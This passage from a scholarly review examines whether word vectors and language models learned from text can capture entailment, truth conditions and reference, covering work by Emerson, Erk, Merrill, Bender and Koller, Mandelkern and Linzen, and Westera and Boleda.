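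Whether training finds suitable weights depends on the quantifiers in the text. "A dog barks" implies "An animal barks", so in true sentences with "a", the general word can appear in every context where the specific one does. With "every" the inclusion is reversed, because whatever is true of every animal is also true of every dog. Lo and colleagues generated artificial corpora of each kind. On those that followed the distributional inclusion hypothesis, the original training had an AUC of at least 0.99 for small hierarchies and 0.94 for WordNet's nouns. On the WordNet corpus with "every", the AUC fell to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

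The researchers therefore added a training goal for universal sentences. For "Every dog barks", this goal moves the whole region of dogs inside the region of things that bark. On the artificial corpora containing "every", the addition raised the AUC to about 0.98 for small hierarchies and 0.68 for WordNet.

They then trained on 36 million parsed sentences from Wikipedia, this time without restricting them to verbs with subjects and objects. The table gives the AUC on four sets of word pairs:

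| Method | Kotlerman | LEDS | WBLESS | EVALution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| WeedsPrec | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| truth functions, original training | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| truth functions with the added goal | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The added goal improved results on every dataset, but WeedsPrec, a ratio of counts from the same corpus, did better on all of them. The improvement cannot come from interpreting quantifiers, because the researchers applied the goal to all the sentences, whatever their quantifiers. They did this because the system cannot represent the set of things that are both excited and dogs, which "Every excited dog barks" requires. They conclude that the goal made the functions more sensitive to how general a word is. On WBLESS, the system was slightly better than WeedsPrec at rejecting reversed pairs (0.78 against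 0.75) but much worse at rejecting random ones (0.70 against 0.84).

The assumption that writers choose at random among the true words may be part of the problem. People seldom write that an animal is barking, as the earlier counts for "bark" showed, so a system that makes this assumption will tend to infer that "animal" is seldom true of things that bark. Emerson and Copestake acknowledge that the choice can depend on the speaker's intentions, and they simplified the choice to make training possible.

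### What a speaker can infer about alligators

Erk (2016), in *What do you know about an alligator when you know the company*, makes a weaker claim about what can be learned from text. Many people can use "banyan" correctly without being able to recognise a banyan tree, because they know that it is a tree. In Erk's terms, they know some properties of banyans but not the word's extension. She argues that word vectors can provide this kind of partial knowledge.

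Her example is a speaker who knows about crocodiles but not alligators, and notices that the two words occur in similar contexts. The speaker's beliefs are a probability distribution over possible situations, which Erk calls worlds. In some of these all alligators are dangerous, and in others they are not. The similarity of the two words changes the probability of each world by Bayes' rule:

P(world | similarity) = P(similarity | world) × P(world) / P(similarity)

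To find out how probable a given similarity is, Erk compared the cosines of familiar nouns with the proportion of listed properties that they share. The best straight line through the data was

expected similarity = 0.35 + 1.80 × property overlap

The line explains only about 20 per cent of the variation, and for an overlap of 0.4 it predicts a cosine of 1.07, which is impossible. But it correctly shows that a high cosine is more likely in worlds where alligators and crocodiles have much in common.

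In the experiment, each world contains ten entities. One coin toss decides whether an entity is an alligator, and another decides whether it is a crocodile. All crocodiles are dangerous, scaly animals, and further coin tosses decide whether each other entity has these properties. A counterexample to "All alligators are dangerous" is a harmless alligator, and each entity has a 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 probability of being one. The probability that none of the ten is a counterexample is 0.875¹⁰ = 0.26, which is the speaker's belief in the sentence before considering the similarity.

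| Sentence | Similarity of "alligator" to | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alligators are dangerous | crocodile (0.93) | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| All alligators are edible | trout (0.68) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| All alligators are animals | crocodile | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| All alligators are animals | trout | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| All alligators are animals | crocodile and trout | 0.53 | 0.80 |

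Erk stresses that only the increases matter, since the absolute numbers depend on choices such as using ten entities. Higher similarity produces a larger increase, and evidence from two words accumulates. She draws no conclusion from low similarity, since "dog" and "mammal" appear in different contexts partly because "mammal" is a more formal word.

The method has the same problem with co-hyponyms that similarity has. Being a crocodile is one of the properties counted in the overlap, so the same evidence also makes "All alligators are crocodiles" more probable. A speaker who already knows that no alligator is a crocodile can rule out the worlds where that sentence is true, but the vectors don't supply that information, nor do they determine which entities are alligators.

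### Vectors made of truth values

The remaining proposals begin with truth and derive vectors from it. Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Formal Semantics*, sample many models in the logical sense, under constraints on what is possible and what is likely. A sentence's vector then lists its truth value in each model. With five sampled models, it might look like this:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
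|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An animal is asleep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog is asleep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a sample of the sentence's truth conditions. Swapping the zeros and ones negates a sentence, and multiplying two sentences' vectors entry by entry joins them with "and". The sentence "A dog is asleep and no dog is asleep" is 0 in every model, so a contradiction has a probability of exactly 0, unlike with Grefenstette's graded truth vectors.

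Entailment can also be read directly from the vectors. "An animal is asleep" is true in both models where "A dog is asleep" is true, so its probability given "A dog is asleep" is 1. The probability of "A dog is asleep" given "An animal is asleep" is 2/3. The vectors also give graded similarity. For example, the cosine of the first two rows is 0.82. Venhuizen and colleagues trained a neural network to produce such vectors as it processes a sentence word by word, which lets them measure how unexpected each word is.

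These entailments depend on which models are sampled. If M3 were missing, "An animal is asleep" would appear to entail "A dog is asleep", because no remaining model would contain a sleeping cat without a sleeping dog. More sampling can fill an accidental gap like this, but if the constraints mistakenly allow a dog that isn't an animal, the vectors will reflect that mistake however many models are sampled.

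Kuzmenko and Herbelot (2019), in *Distributional Semantics in the Real World*, took their facts from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 images in which people have labelled objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They used the labels but not the images. Each labelled object has its own identifier and a vector of zeros and ones showing what is true of it, such as being black or being on a building. Adding up the vectors of all the dogs gives the vector for "dog".

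Vectors built from relations alone correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of how related two words are, and at 0.29 with the SimLex ratings of similarity. Count vectors from a similar amount of Wikipedia text scored between 0.16 and 0.23 on relatedness and below 0.04 on similarity. The comparison is rough because each set of vectors covered different test pairs, and the image labels covered only 216 of the 999 SimLex pairs. Vectors built from attributes alone scored only 0.18 on relatedness and 0.11 on similarity, so the relations between things were more informative than their appearance.

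Kuzmenko and Herbelot show that graded similarity does not require a corpus of ordinary text. But the summing that produces it discards the individuals. The summed vector for "dog" can record how many dogs are black, but not which ones, or whether they are also the ones on sofas. Those facts remain in the labelled data, which already give the extension of "dog" for the objects in the images.

### Text, annotation and stipulation

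Functional Distributional Semantics comes closest to getting truth from text, but it needs more than the text. In Emerson's 2020 version, the probability of choosing a word is proportional to the probability that it is true. Halving every truth function would leave the probability of choosing each word unchanged, so we can't tell from the corpus whether "dog" is true of a typical dog with probability 0.9 or 0.45. Emerson noticed that training might push all the truth values towards 0, and added a training goal that makes the observed words likely to be true as well as likely to be chosen. The goal relies on a sensible assumption about sincere writers, which Emerson supplied and the model did not learn from the text.

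In Erk's account, text supplies only the similarity of two words, while the facts about crocodiles come from what the speaker already knows. Venhuizen and colleagues stipulate the constraints on their models, which makes the logic exact but requires someone to decide what is possible. Image annotators can report facts about particular dogs, but they leave out a great deal, and few would label a dog a "domestic animal". To include such general terms, Kuzmenko and Herbelot took them from WordNet.

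Annotation can also supply the entity features that the truth functions lack. *Functional Distributional Semantics* had to invent features for entities that were never observed, so applying its function for "dog" to Rex requires first deciding which features Rex has. *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* (2022) trains the framework on visual data, and argues that it is sounder to connect perception to entities than to word vectors. A photograph shows a particular dog, whereas a word vector summarises how people write about dogs in general.

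## Whether entailment can be recovered from text statistics

When word vectors fail to capture entailment, either they have lost information that was in the corpus, or the corpus never contained it. A hypothetical learner with unlimited text, who knows exactly how often any sentence follows any other, helps separate the two cases. If even this learner could not work out that "A dog is asleep" entails "An animal is asleep", no better way of building vectors would help.

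### Learning from statements of equality

Computer programs are a convenient place to start because their meanings are exact. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a learner that saw only the text of programs could never learn what running them does. One reply was that programmers also write tests. A line such as "assert x == 3" tells the computer to check that x equals 3, and programmers normally write it expecting the check to succeed. The text therefore contains evidence that two expressions have the same value. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

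In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much meaning a learner could acquire from text alone. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any chosen context, and it always gets a correct answer. This gives it more information than a real corpus would, since a corpus covers only what its writers happened to address.

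The learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, because 2 + 2 is 4 inside any larger sum. To number an expression, the learner tests all possible strings in a fixed order and records the position of the first one with the same value. If the order begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the search stops at the fifth string for both "2 + 2" and "1 + 3". Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

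Merrill and colleagues extend this to entailment by letting the learner query whether one expression entails another. For each expression, the learner stores its relation to every earlier string in an ordered list. One of any two expressions comes later in the list, so its record shows whether either entails the other. But the learner is given these answers, and the size of each record grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

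Without transparency, the learner's task can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number *n* is less than M. Anyone who knew M could run every program easily, but the learner has to work out which checks come out true without knowing it. Suppose the learner has asked about numbers up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". M could be infinite, so that the check always succeeds, or it could be 1,001, so that the check fails from 1,001 onwards. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M still fits all the answers.

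This result is narrow. If *n* never exceeds a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each question can halve the range of possible values. The proof also requires the learner to make no mistakes, a standard we don't apply to people. Merrill and colleagues do not claim a proof about English, though they expect its greater complexity to make the task harder. A corpus also combines the statements of many writers, who may disagree about which expressions are equivalent. However, English text offers more kinds of evidence than statements of equality.

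### What happens when context changes the meaning

The proof for transparent languages doesn't show that a neural network would find the solution. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this with a small logical language. They trained language models on 819 million lines that equated two formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true and F is false. T and F never stood alone on one side, so no line directly gave the value of a formula. They then trained a probe to predict from the vectors of two new formulas whether the formulas had the same value.

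The probe was 98.8 per cent accurate with a model built like GPT-2, compared with 50 per cent for an untrained model. A second test used an altered language in which meaning depended on context. The formula (¬T) ∨ T is true in ordinary logic but false in the altered language, because "¬T" turns any T in the part of the formula beside it into F. Accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent, although the grammar was the same and the formulas were only slightly longer.

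Even in the transparent language, success depended on including some very dull lines in the training data:

| Lines included for each pair of formulas | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| *a* = *b* | 50.5 |
| *a* = *b*, *b* = *a* | 50.3 |
| *a* = *b*, *a* = *a*, *b* = *b* | 92.7 |
| all four | 98.8 |

The model apparently needed lines like *a* = *a* to learn what the equals sign means. People rarely write such statements. Wu and colleagues note that a text that calls corgis the cutest dogs is unlikely to add that corgis are corgis.

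Their second model, built like RoBERTa, shows that a probe can miss information a model contains. On the transparent language, a simple probe of its vectors performed at chance, but the model itself was 95.4 per cent accurate when it had to fill in a formula's value. On the altered language, both methods performed at chance.

In English, too, context determines whether swapping two expressions for the same thing can change a sentence's truth conditions. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" have different truth conditions, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" do not differ in this way. Wu and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of pair using vectors from GPT-2 and BERT. It was always right on simple sentences, where it only had to notice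 a verb like "wants". When each sentence joined a clause of each kind with "and", accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 per cent for BERT. Retraining the models on enough labelled examples raised it to nearly 100 per cent, though they may have learned some other shortcut. Both models date from before 2020, so the failure is weak evidence about current ones.

### A test based on redundancy

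People also reveal something about meaning through the sentences they put together. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who has just said "I have two cats". The speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts this, or "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. "One is orange" is a normal continuation. Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had turned this observation into a test for entailment in 2022.

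They assumed that writers follow Grice's principles and try to be truthful and informative without wasting words. After a sentence *x*, the probability that such a writer continues with *y* is proportional to

exp( information that *y* adds − cost of *y* )

Long or complicated sentences take more effort. The writer can also end the text, which adds no information and takes a little effort.

If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information after *x*. Only cost then distinguishes continuing with *y* from ending the text, so

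P(*x*, then *y*) / P(*x*, then end) = exp( cost of ending − cost of *y* )

Nothing on the right depends on *x*. The ratio is therefore the same after every sentence that entails *y*, and one of those is *y* itself. This means that we can replace the unknown costs with another ratio of text probabilities:

P(*x*, then *y*) / P(*x*, then end) = P(*y*, then *y*) / P(*y*, then end)

In other words, *y* is as redundant after *x* as it would be after *y*. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side. It is 0 if *x* entails *y*, and normally positive if *y* adds something.

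Suppose that writers continue as follows (the percentages are invented):

| First sentence | Text ends | "An animal is asleep" | "A dog is asleep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| An animal is asleep | 20% | 0.1% | 4% |

We test whether the dog sentence entails the animal sentence by comparing 0.1/20 in the first row with 0.1/20 in the second. They are equal, so the score is ln 1 = 0. For the reverse, we compare 4/20 = 0.2 with 0.1/20 = 0.005. The ratio is 40, so the score is ln 40 = 3.69. The test gets the direction right from these frequencies alone.

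According to the original proof, a score of 0 always indicates entailment, but a later correction added an exception. A sentence that nearly contradicts *x* can also score 0, because it is false in nearly all situations but very informative in the few where it is true.

### How much text the test needs

Reading these probabilities off a corpus takes an enormous amount of text, because most sentences are so rare. The 2022 estimate for sentences of *L* words comes to about

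1,280 × 21^(*L* + 1)

training sentences, enough to keep the error in the score below 1 about nine times out of ten. It assumes that English offers roughly 20 plausible choices for each next word, so every additional word multiplies the requirement by 21. For four words, as in "A dog is asleep", the formula gives about 5 billion sentences, on the order of what GPT-3 was trained on. For ten words it gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, tens of millions of times as many.

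A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, so it doesn't have to count whole sentences. But the test also needs the probability that a writer says the same thing twice in a row. This hardly ever happens, so a model can estimate that probability badly and still predict ordinary text well. The 2022 experiments avoided the problem by using simulated writers and a language with only three possible situations and seven sentences. In that setting, the test distinguished entailment from non-entailment, and a simple language model needed less data than counting did.

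Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved, more generally, that complete knowledge of text probabilities determines entailment if interpretations of a language that disagree about what entails what always give at least one text different probabilities. Otherwise, two such interpretations could lead people to write exactly the same texts equally often, and the corpus couldn't be used to tell them apart. This is probably the best available answer to the question about the unlimited learner. Entailment is recoverable in principle as long as it affects what people write, and it would be surprising if it didn't. But the proof doesn't provide a method for recovering it, and a method that works for one kind of writer may fail for another.

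For example, a writer might be truthful but not care about being informative. After each sentence, this writer picks at random from all the true sentences and the option of ending the text. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is available whenever *x* is true, so it is as probable as ending the text and the score is again 0. If *x* does not entail *y*, then *y* is sometimes false when *x* is true. The writer can't choose it in those cases, so it is less probable than ending the text and the score is below 0. Non-entailment therefore lowers the score for this writer, whereas it normally raises the score for Grice's writer.

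### The test runs backwards on real language models

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues ran the test on real sentences, using probabilities from the smallest and largest models in six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took sentence pairs from RTE, MultiNLI and two newer inference datasets, WANLI and ANLI, and counted both neutral and contradictory pairs as non-entailments.

With the largest Llama 2 model, the score distinguished entailments from other pairs better than chance on all four datasets, and better than a baseline based only on sentence length. However, entailed sentences tended to score higher than the rest, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contradictions should score low in any case, but leaving them out changed the result little.

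Models that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on this reversed test. The accuracy of Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, rose steadily during training. When the researchers fitted weights to the four log probabilities in the score, the signs were mostly reversed too. The terms for repeated sentences got smaller weights, perhaps because such models tend to copy and so overestimate how often people repeat themselves.

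The researchers also built pairs around particular words and constructions:

| First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | reversed |
| Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | reversed |
| All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | reversed |
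| I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | original |

Pairs with numbers, such as "at least two" and "at least one", also mostly followed the original direction. The last row of the table is what Grice would predict, since people don't normally say "I saw James" and then add "I saw James or Olivia".

These pairs help test whether the higher scores for entailed sentences reflect only similarity, which has often been mistaken for entailment in word vectors. An entailed sentence often shares its topic and many of its words with the premise, and a language model assigns a higher probability to a continuation on the same topic. Similarity may well explain part of the result on the four large datasets, because the researchers controlled only for length. It can't explain the first row of the table, where both candidates are ordinary sentences about someone from the premise.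 The second and third rows are weaker evidence, because "Liam baked Noah" could score low for being strange and "None of the crops failed" for being a contradiction.

Models can also rely on cruder statistics, such as word frequency, when they judge entailment directly. *Sources of LLM Hallucination in Natural Language Inference* (2023) reports that three language models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the terms in the hypothesis were more frequent than those in the premise. Picking the more frequent of two nouns was also a decent way to guess which was the hypernym.

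### Why people repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues suspected that people write more redundantly than the theory assumes. To check, they took runs of six consecutive sentences from six collections of text and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They kept a case only if two automatic classifiers agreed on it and it passed a manual check. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. They estimated that a writer who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one entailed sentence in 22,000, so the observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times that limit.

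About 44 per cent of the entailed sentences were repetitions. One restaurant reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. A second reviewer described watery oysters that tasted of salt water and finished with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

Speakers may repeat themselves because listeners miss things. If this explained the reversal, it should disappear when the first sentence already occurs several times, because the listener would have heard it. But the reversal remained when the sentence was repeated up to several times in the models' input. The repetition made the test more accurate, but adding blank spaces had nearly the same effect, so the extra text probably helped by allowing the models to do more computation.

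They found conclusions more promising. A conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, so its cost should depend on what came before. Let Δ(*x*, *y*) be the amount by which *x* lowers the cost of *y*. The score then becomes

score = original score + Δ(*x*, *y*) − Δ(*y*, *y*)

Where *x* entails *y*, the original score is 0, but *x* often also helps to explain *y*, which raises the score. If the increase is large enough, entailed sentences score higher than neutral ones. Suppose a neutral sentence has an original score of 2 and no increase, while an entailed one has an increase of 5. Ignoring the last term, their scores are 2 and 5, which reverses the original order.

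This account fits the oyster example, but it is more a sketch than a theory. It doesn't specify how to measure Δ, so some choice of Δ could fit almost any pattern of scores, and it doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow which direction. Merrill and colleagues also tested the effect of inserting irrelevant sentences, such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score fell as they added more of these sentences, as the account predicts, but only the largest models showed this consistently. They also acknowledge that the models may systematically misestimate the probabilities, in which case the reversal would not be evidence about human writers.

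The reversal is a practical problem for a learner with unlimited text. The score carries information about entailment, but to use it the learner must know whether a higher score indicates entailment or non-entailment. The researchers determined this from sentence pairs that people had already labelled.

### From sentences back to words

All these results concern whole sentences and the order in which people write them, which a table of word contexts does not record. In the worked example, writers often follow "An animal is asleep" with "A dog is asleep" and seldom do the reverse. If the context window covers the whole text and ignores order, swapping the two sentences in every text that consists of just this pair changes none of the counts, and therefore none of the vectors computed from them. But the entailment test now gives the opposite answer, that "An animal is asleep" entails "A dog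 is asleep" (assuming that the two sentences were equally common as openings).

Word vectors can therefore lack information about entailment that their own corpus contains. The poor results of inclusion measures are evidence about word counts and don't establish what a system that reads sentences in order could learn. The reversed test succeeded on Llama 2 as a whole, so its success is not evidence about the model's word vectors.

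Entailments between sentences might be used to infer entailments between words. If "A dog is asleep" entails "An animal is asleep", and the same holds for "barking", "hungry" and many other predicates, then "dog" probably entails "animal". Vectors could store the result, as they did for the compressed Hearst patterns. But this would require a reliable test for entailment between sentences, and so far the direction of the test changes with the construction.

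## Whether words refer, and whether a theory of word meaning must say so

The vector for "dog" can't pick out Rex and Bella, but this counts against it only if a theory of word meaning has to specify what words apply to. Some linguists and philosophers deny that it does. Others think it does, but disagree about what connects a word to the things it names. Most of them now argue about language models, but much of what they say also applies to word vectors, since both are learned from text.

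### Circular definitions and the octopus

Suppose you know no Chinese and have only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up a word, find other words you don't know, look those up, and never reach anything but more Chinese. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this example to ask how symbols could get their meaning from anything but other meaningless symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) extends the question to vectors. A table of contexts looks rather like the dictionary, since it describes "dog" using "vet" and "tail", which are also just words.

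The usual remedy is grounding, a connection between words and the world that does not depend only on other words. Not every word needs its own connection, since someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that readers can escape the circle of definitions once they know enough of the defining words, and asks how large that starting vocabulary has to be.

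Bender and Koller (2020) apply the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it taps the cable and is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works well for small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply.

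The octopus story contains a prediction about conversation that now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models give sensible advice about bears, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, find it hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all. But the story also contains a claim about reference, that the octopus could not tell a coconut from a mango if it saw both. A model's skill in conversation does not refute that claim.

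Bender and Koller illustrate this claim with a second thought experiment. A learner gets any amount of English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. It must then count the jumping dogs in a photograph. They admit that the test is absurdly unfair, because it requires a link between words and pictures that the training data don't provide.

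It may be possible to link word vectors to the things the words refer to. Programs have learned to translate between languages without any example translations, by lining up the word vectors of one language with those of the other. If vectors for pictures of dogs, cats and hatchets are arranged relative to one another much as the word vectors are, a program might match words to pictures in the same way. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites evidence that a model trained on text recovers important parts of the geometry of colour, and that a few grounded examples are enough to align language models' representations with the real structure.

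Bender and Koller say that if translation programs trained without real translations became as accurate as those trained with them, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their conclusion about vectors made from text alone still stands, because photographs and labelled examples are not text. But those vectors might lack only a little. The classifier that located countries from their word vectors needed a database to supply only some of the latitudes and could then estimate the rest.

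### Peano and the ants

Another response is that the words in a corpus are more than shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. In a second case, Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a very short article and sends it in a text message. The article was wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something false about him, so his use of the name must refer to Peano.

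Luke's beliefs can't explain this, since they fit Gödel better. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the name, which runs through a community of speakers back to Peano. This is externalism about reference, a view they take from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that people who cannot tell elms from beeches still say something false when they call an elm a beech. Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they defer to experts.

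If a language model is trained on the sentence that Luke read, its word "Peano" has the same history as Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's word would then also refer to Peano, provided that the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave open whether it belongs.

None of this would make it possible to identify Rex and Bella from a vector. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel, so a word can have a referent that its user can't identify. In another of Putnam's examples, Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid that people there call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people on the two planets could write the same texts. The vectors for "water" would then be identical, yet on Putnam's view the words refer to different substances. If he is right, no vector computed from text alone can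 determine a word's extension.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that names and words for natural kinds are the easy cases. The history of "democracy" leads back to concepts in people's minds, not to an object. "Here" refers to wherever the speaker is, and it's unclear where a language model is. They initially grant the argument for names and natural-kind words, which presumably include "dog", but later reject the idea of reference behind it. On their internalist view, people refer, not words, and "Peano" directs a reader to something in the reader's own mental model of the world.

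Baggio and Murphy also want to say that a machine-written biography of Peano can contain errors, which is hard to do if, as they hold, neither the machine nor its words refer to him. They suggest that the text can still be about Peano. That would allow it to be fact-checked, but a theory of aboutness would still have to explain what makes the text about Peano and not Gödel, which the history of the name was supposed to explain.

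Other critics say that a word's history is not enough for reference unless the speaker also has the right intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that Kripke required such an intention. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. They argue that language models cannot have such intentions, so any meaning in their output comes from the reader. Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that the intention required must be very slight, since small children refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. They consider it an open question whether a language model can have even that much.

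One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments is that "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of static vectors, but not of the contextual vectors inside a language model.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, challenges the appeal to history, drawing on work about how to explain why one thing is the case rather than another. The history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but it doesn't follow that history explains why the word refers to anything at all. Ostertag concludes that, in general, history doesn't explain why words refer.

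### What makes something a postage stamp

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus story assumes too much about reference. "Justice" does not refer to an object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" has no referent because such a machine is impossible. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to its referents than it seems. A country could make its stamps out of glass, sell them purely online, or print them larger than a house for very big parcels. People who know the word have not considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its referents cannot determine the concept.

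They propose that a concept's meaning comes from its role, which conceptual role theory defines as its relations to other concepts. A stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. When credit cards became a way to pay, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with one. The octopus knows a good deal about the role of "coconut" and lacks only some parts of it, such as what coconuts look like.

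A formal semanticist could accept the stamp example, because an intension already covers situations that nobody has thought of. The semanticist would still have to explain what gives a word one intension and not another, and conceptual role is a reasonable candidate. Piantadosi and Hill accept reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and say that the right relations let us work out what a word refers to.

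Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that relations alone leave too many interpretations open. A system that handles "and" correctly counts "A and B" as true exactly when A and B are both true. An electronic AND gate has the same pattern, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on. Because the pattern fits voltages or lights as well as statements, something else must make A and B statements that can be true or false.

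A whole language has much more structure than one gate, so far fewer things could fit all of it. Piantadosi and Hill add that because human thought produced the text, it may be possible to infer the thought from the text, much as one can infer gravity from the moon's movements. This is a fair answer to the AND gate example, but it doesn't solve the problem of Twin Earth, where two substances fit all the same relations.

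Static word vectors have a more basic difficulty with conceptual roles. The cosine of "stamp" and "letter" doesn't show which one you attach to the other, just as it doesn't show the direction of an entailment. Piantadosi and Hill are defending language models, whose internal states can interact in many more ways, and they hold that only studying those states can show which meanings a model has. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is empirical.

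### Speakers refer

Boleda and Herbelot (2016) concluded that vectors and formal semantics complement each other. Westera and Boleda (2019) took a bolder position in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*. They agree that word vectors cannot provide reference, truth conditions or entailment, but argue that a theory of word meaning shouldn't have to provide them.

Westera and Boleda hold that "words do not refer, speakers do". In their view, only speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an expression on a particular occasion, involves reference and truth. Expression meaning is what the expression means apart from any occasion. Their example is "The red cat is chasing a mouse". A speaker could use it about an orange cat or a cat that somebody has painted red. The mouse could be a computer device, and in the right setting the sentence could even describe a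 red car driving behind a motorbike. Expression meaning has to serve as a starting point for all these uses.

They argue that no definition covers every use of a word, as Ludwig Wittgenstein said of "game". They also argue that an expression's meaning can't be what people typically mean by it. "Jack and Jill got married" typically conveys that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction. All the uses of an expression have only one thing in common, which is that they are uses of that expression. They conclude that its meaning should be an abstraction over all of those uses, which is what a word vector is.

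The strong view of distributional semantics, as Alessandro Lenci called it, is that distributions provide a model of what expressions mean. The weak view is that they reflect only part of that meaning, so a full theory needs something more. Proposals to combine vectors with logic usually assume the weak view.

Westera and Boleda also distinguish the concept CAT from the concept THEWORDCAT. CAT contains knowledge about cats, such as that they have fur and meow, and lets a person recognise one. THEWORDCAT contains knowledge about the word, such as that it is a noun, that it rhymes with "hat" and what people have used it for. This knowledge helps a hearer work out what a speaker might be using the word for on a particular occasion. The vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, so it models THEWORDCAT. CAT entails ANIMAL because every cat is an animal, but no such entailment holds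 between the concepts of the two words. Westera and Boleda therefore think that looking for lexical entailment in word vectors confuses the two kinds of concept, and that adjusting vectors to capture it makes them worse models of expression meaning.

Their view fits how some programs work. To find the object in a photograph that matches a description, a neural network typically starts from word vectors, combines them with a representation of the image, and identifies the referent only at the end.

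However, an abstraction over uses is limited by what the record of those uses contains. A corpus may show that somebody wrote "the cat", but not which cat they meant. Bender and Koller make a similar point about the slogan "meaning is use", which they take to be about people conveying things to each other in the real world, not about distributions in a corpus. Westera and Boleda allow contexts to include images and sounds, and expect better vectors from data that resemble a language learner's experience. This reply is sensible, but it means their argument is a better defence of an ideal vector than of GloVe or word2vec.

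### Truth conditions and the word "dog"

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1972 that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics". Westera and Boleda answer that people imagine a typical speaker in a typical situation when they judge a sentence's truth conditions, as when they judge that "got married" means "married each other". Westera and Boleda conclude that such judgements are evidence about speaker meaning.

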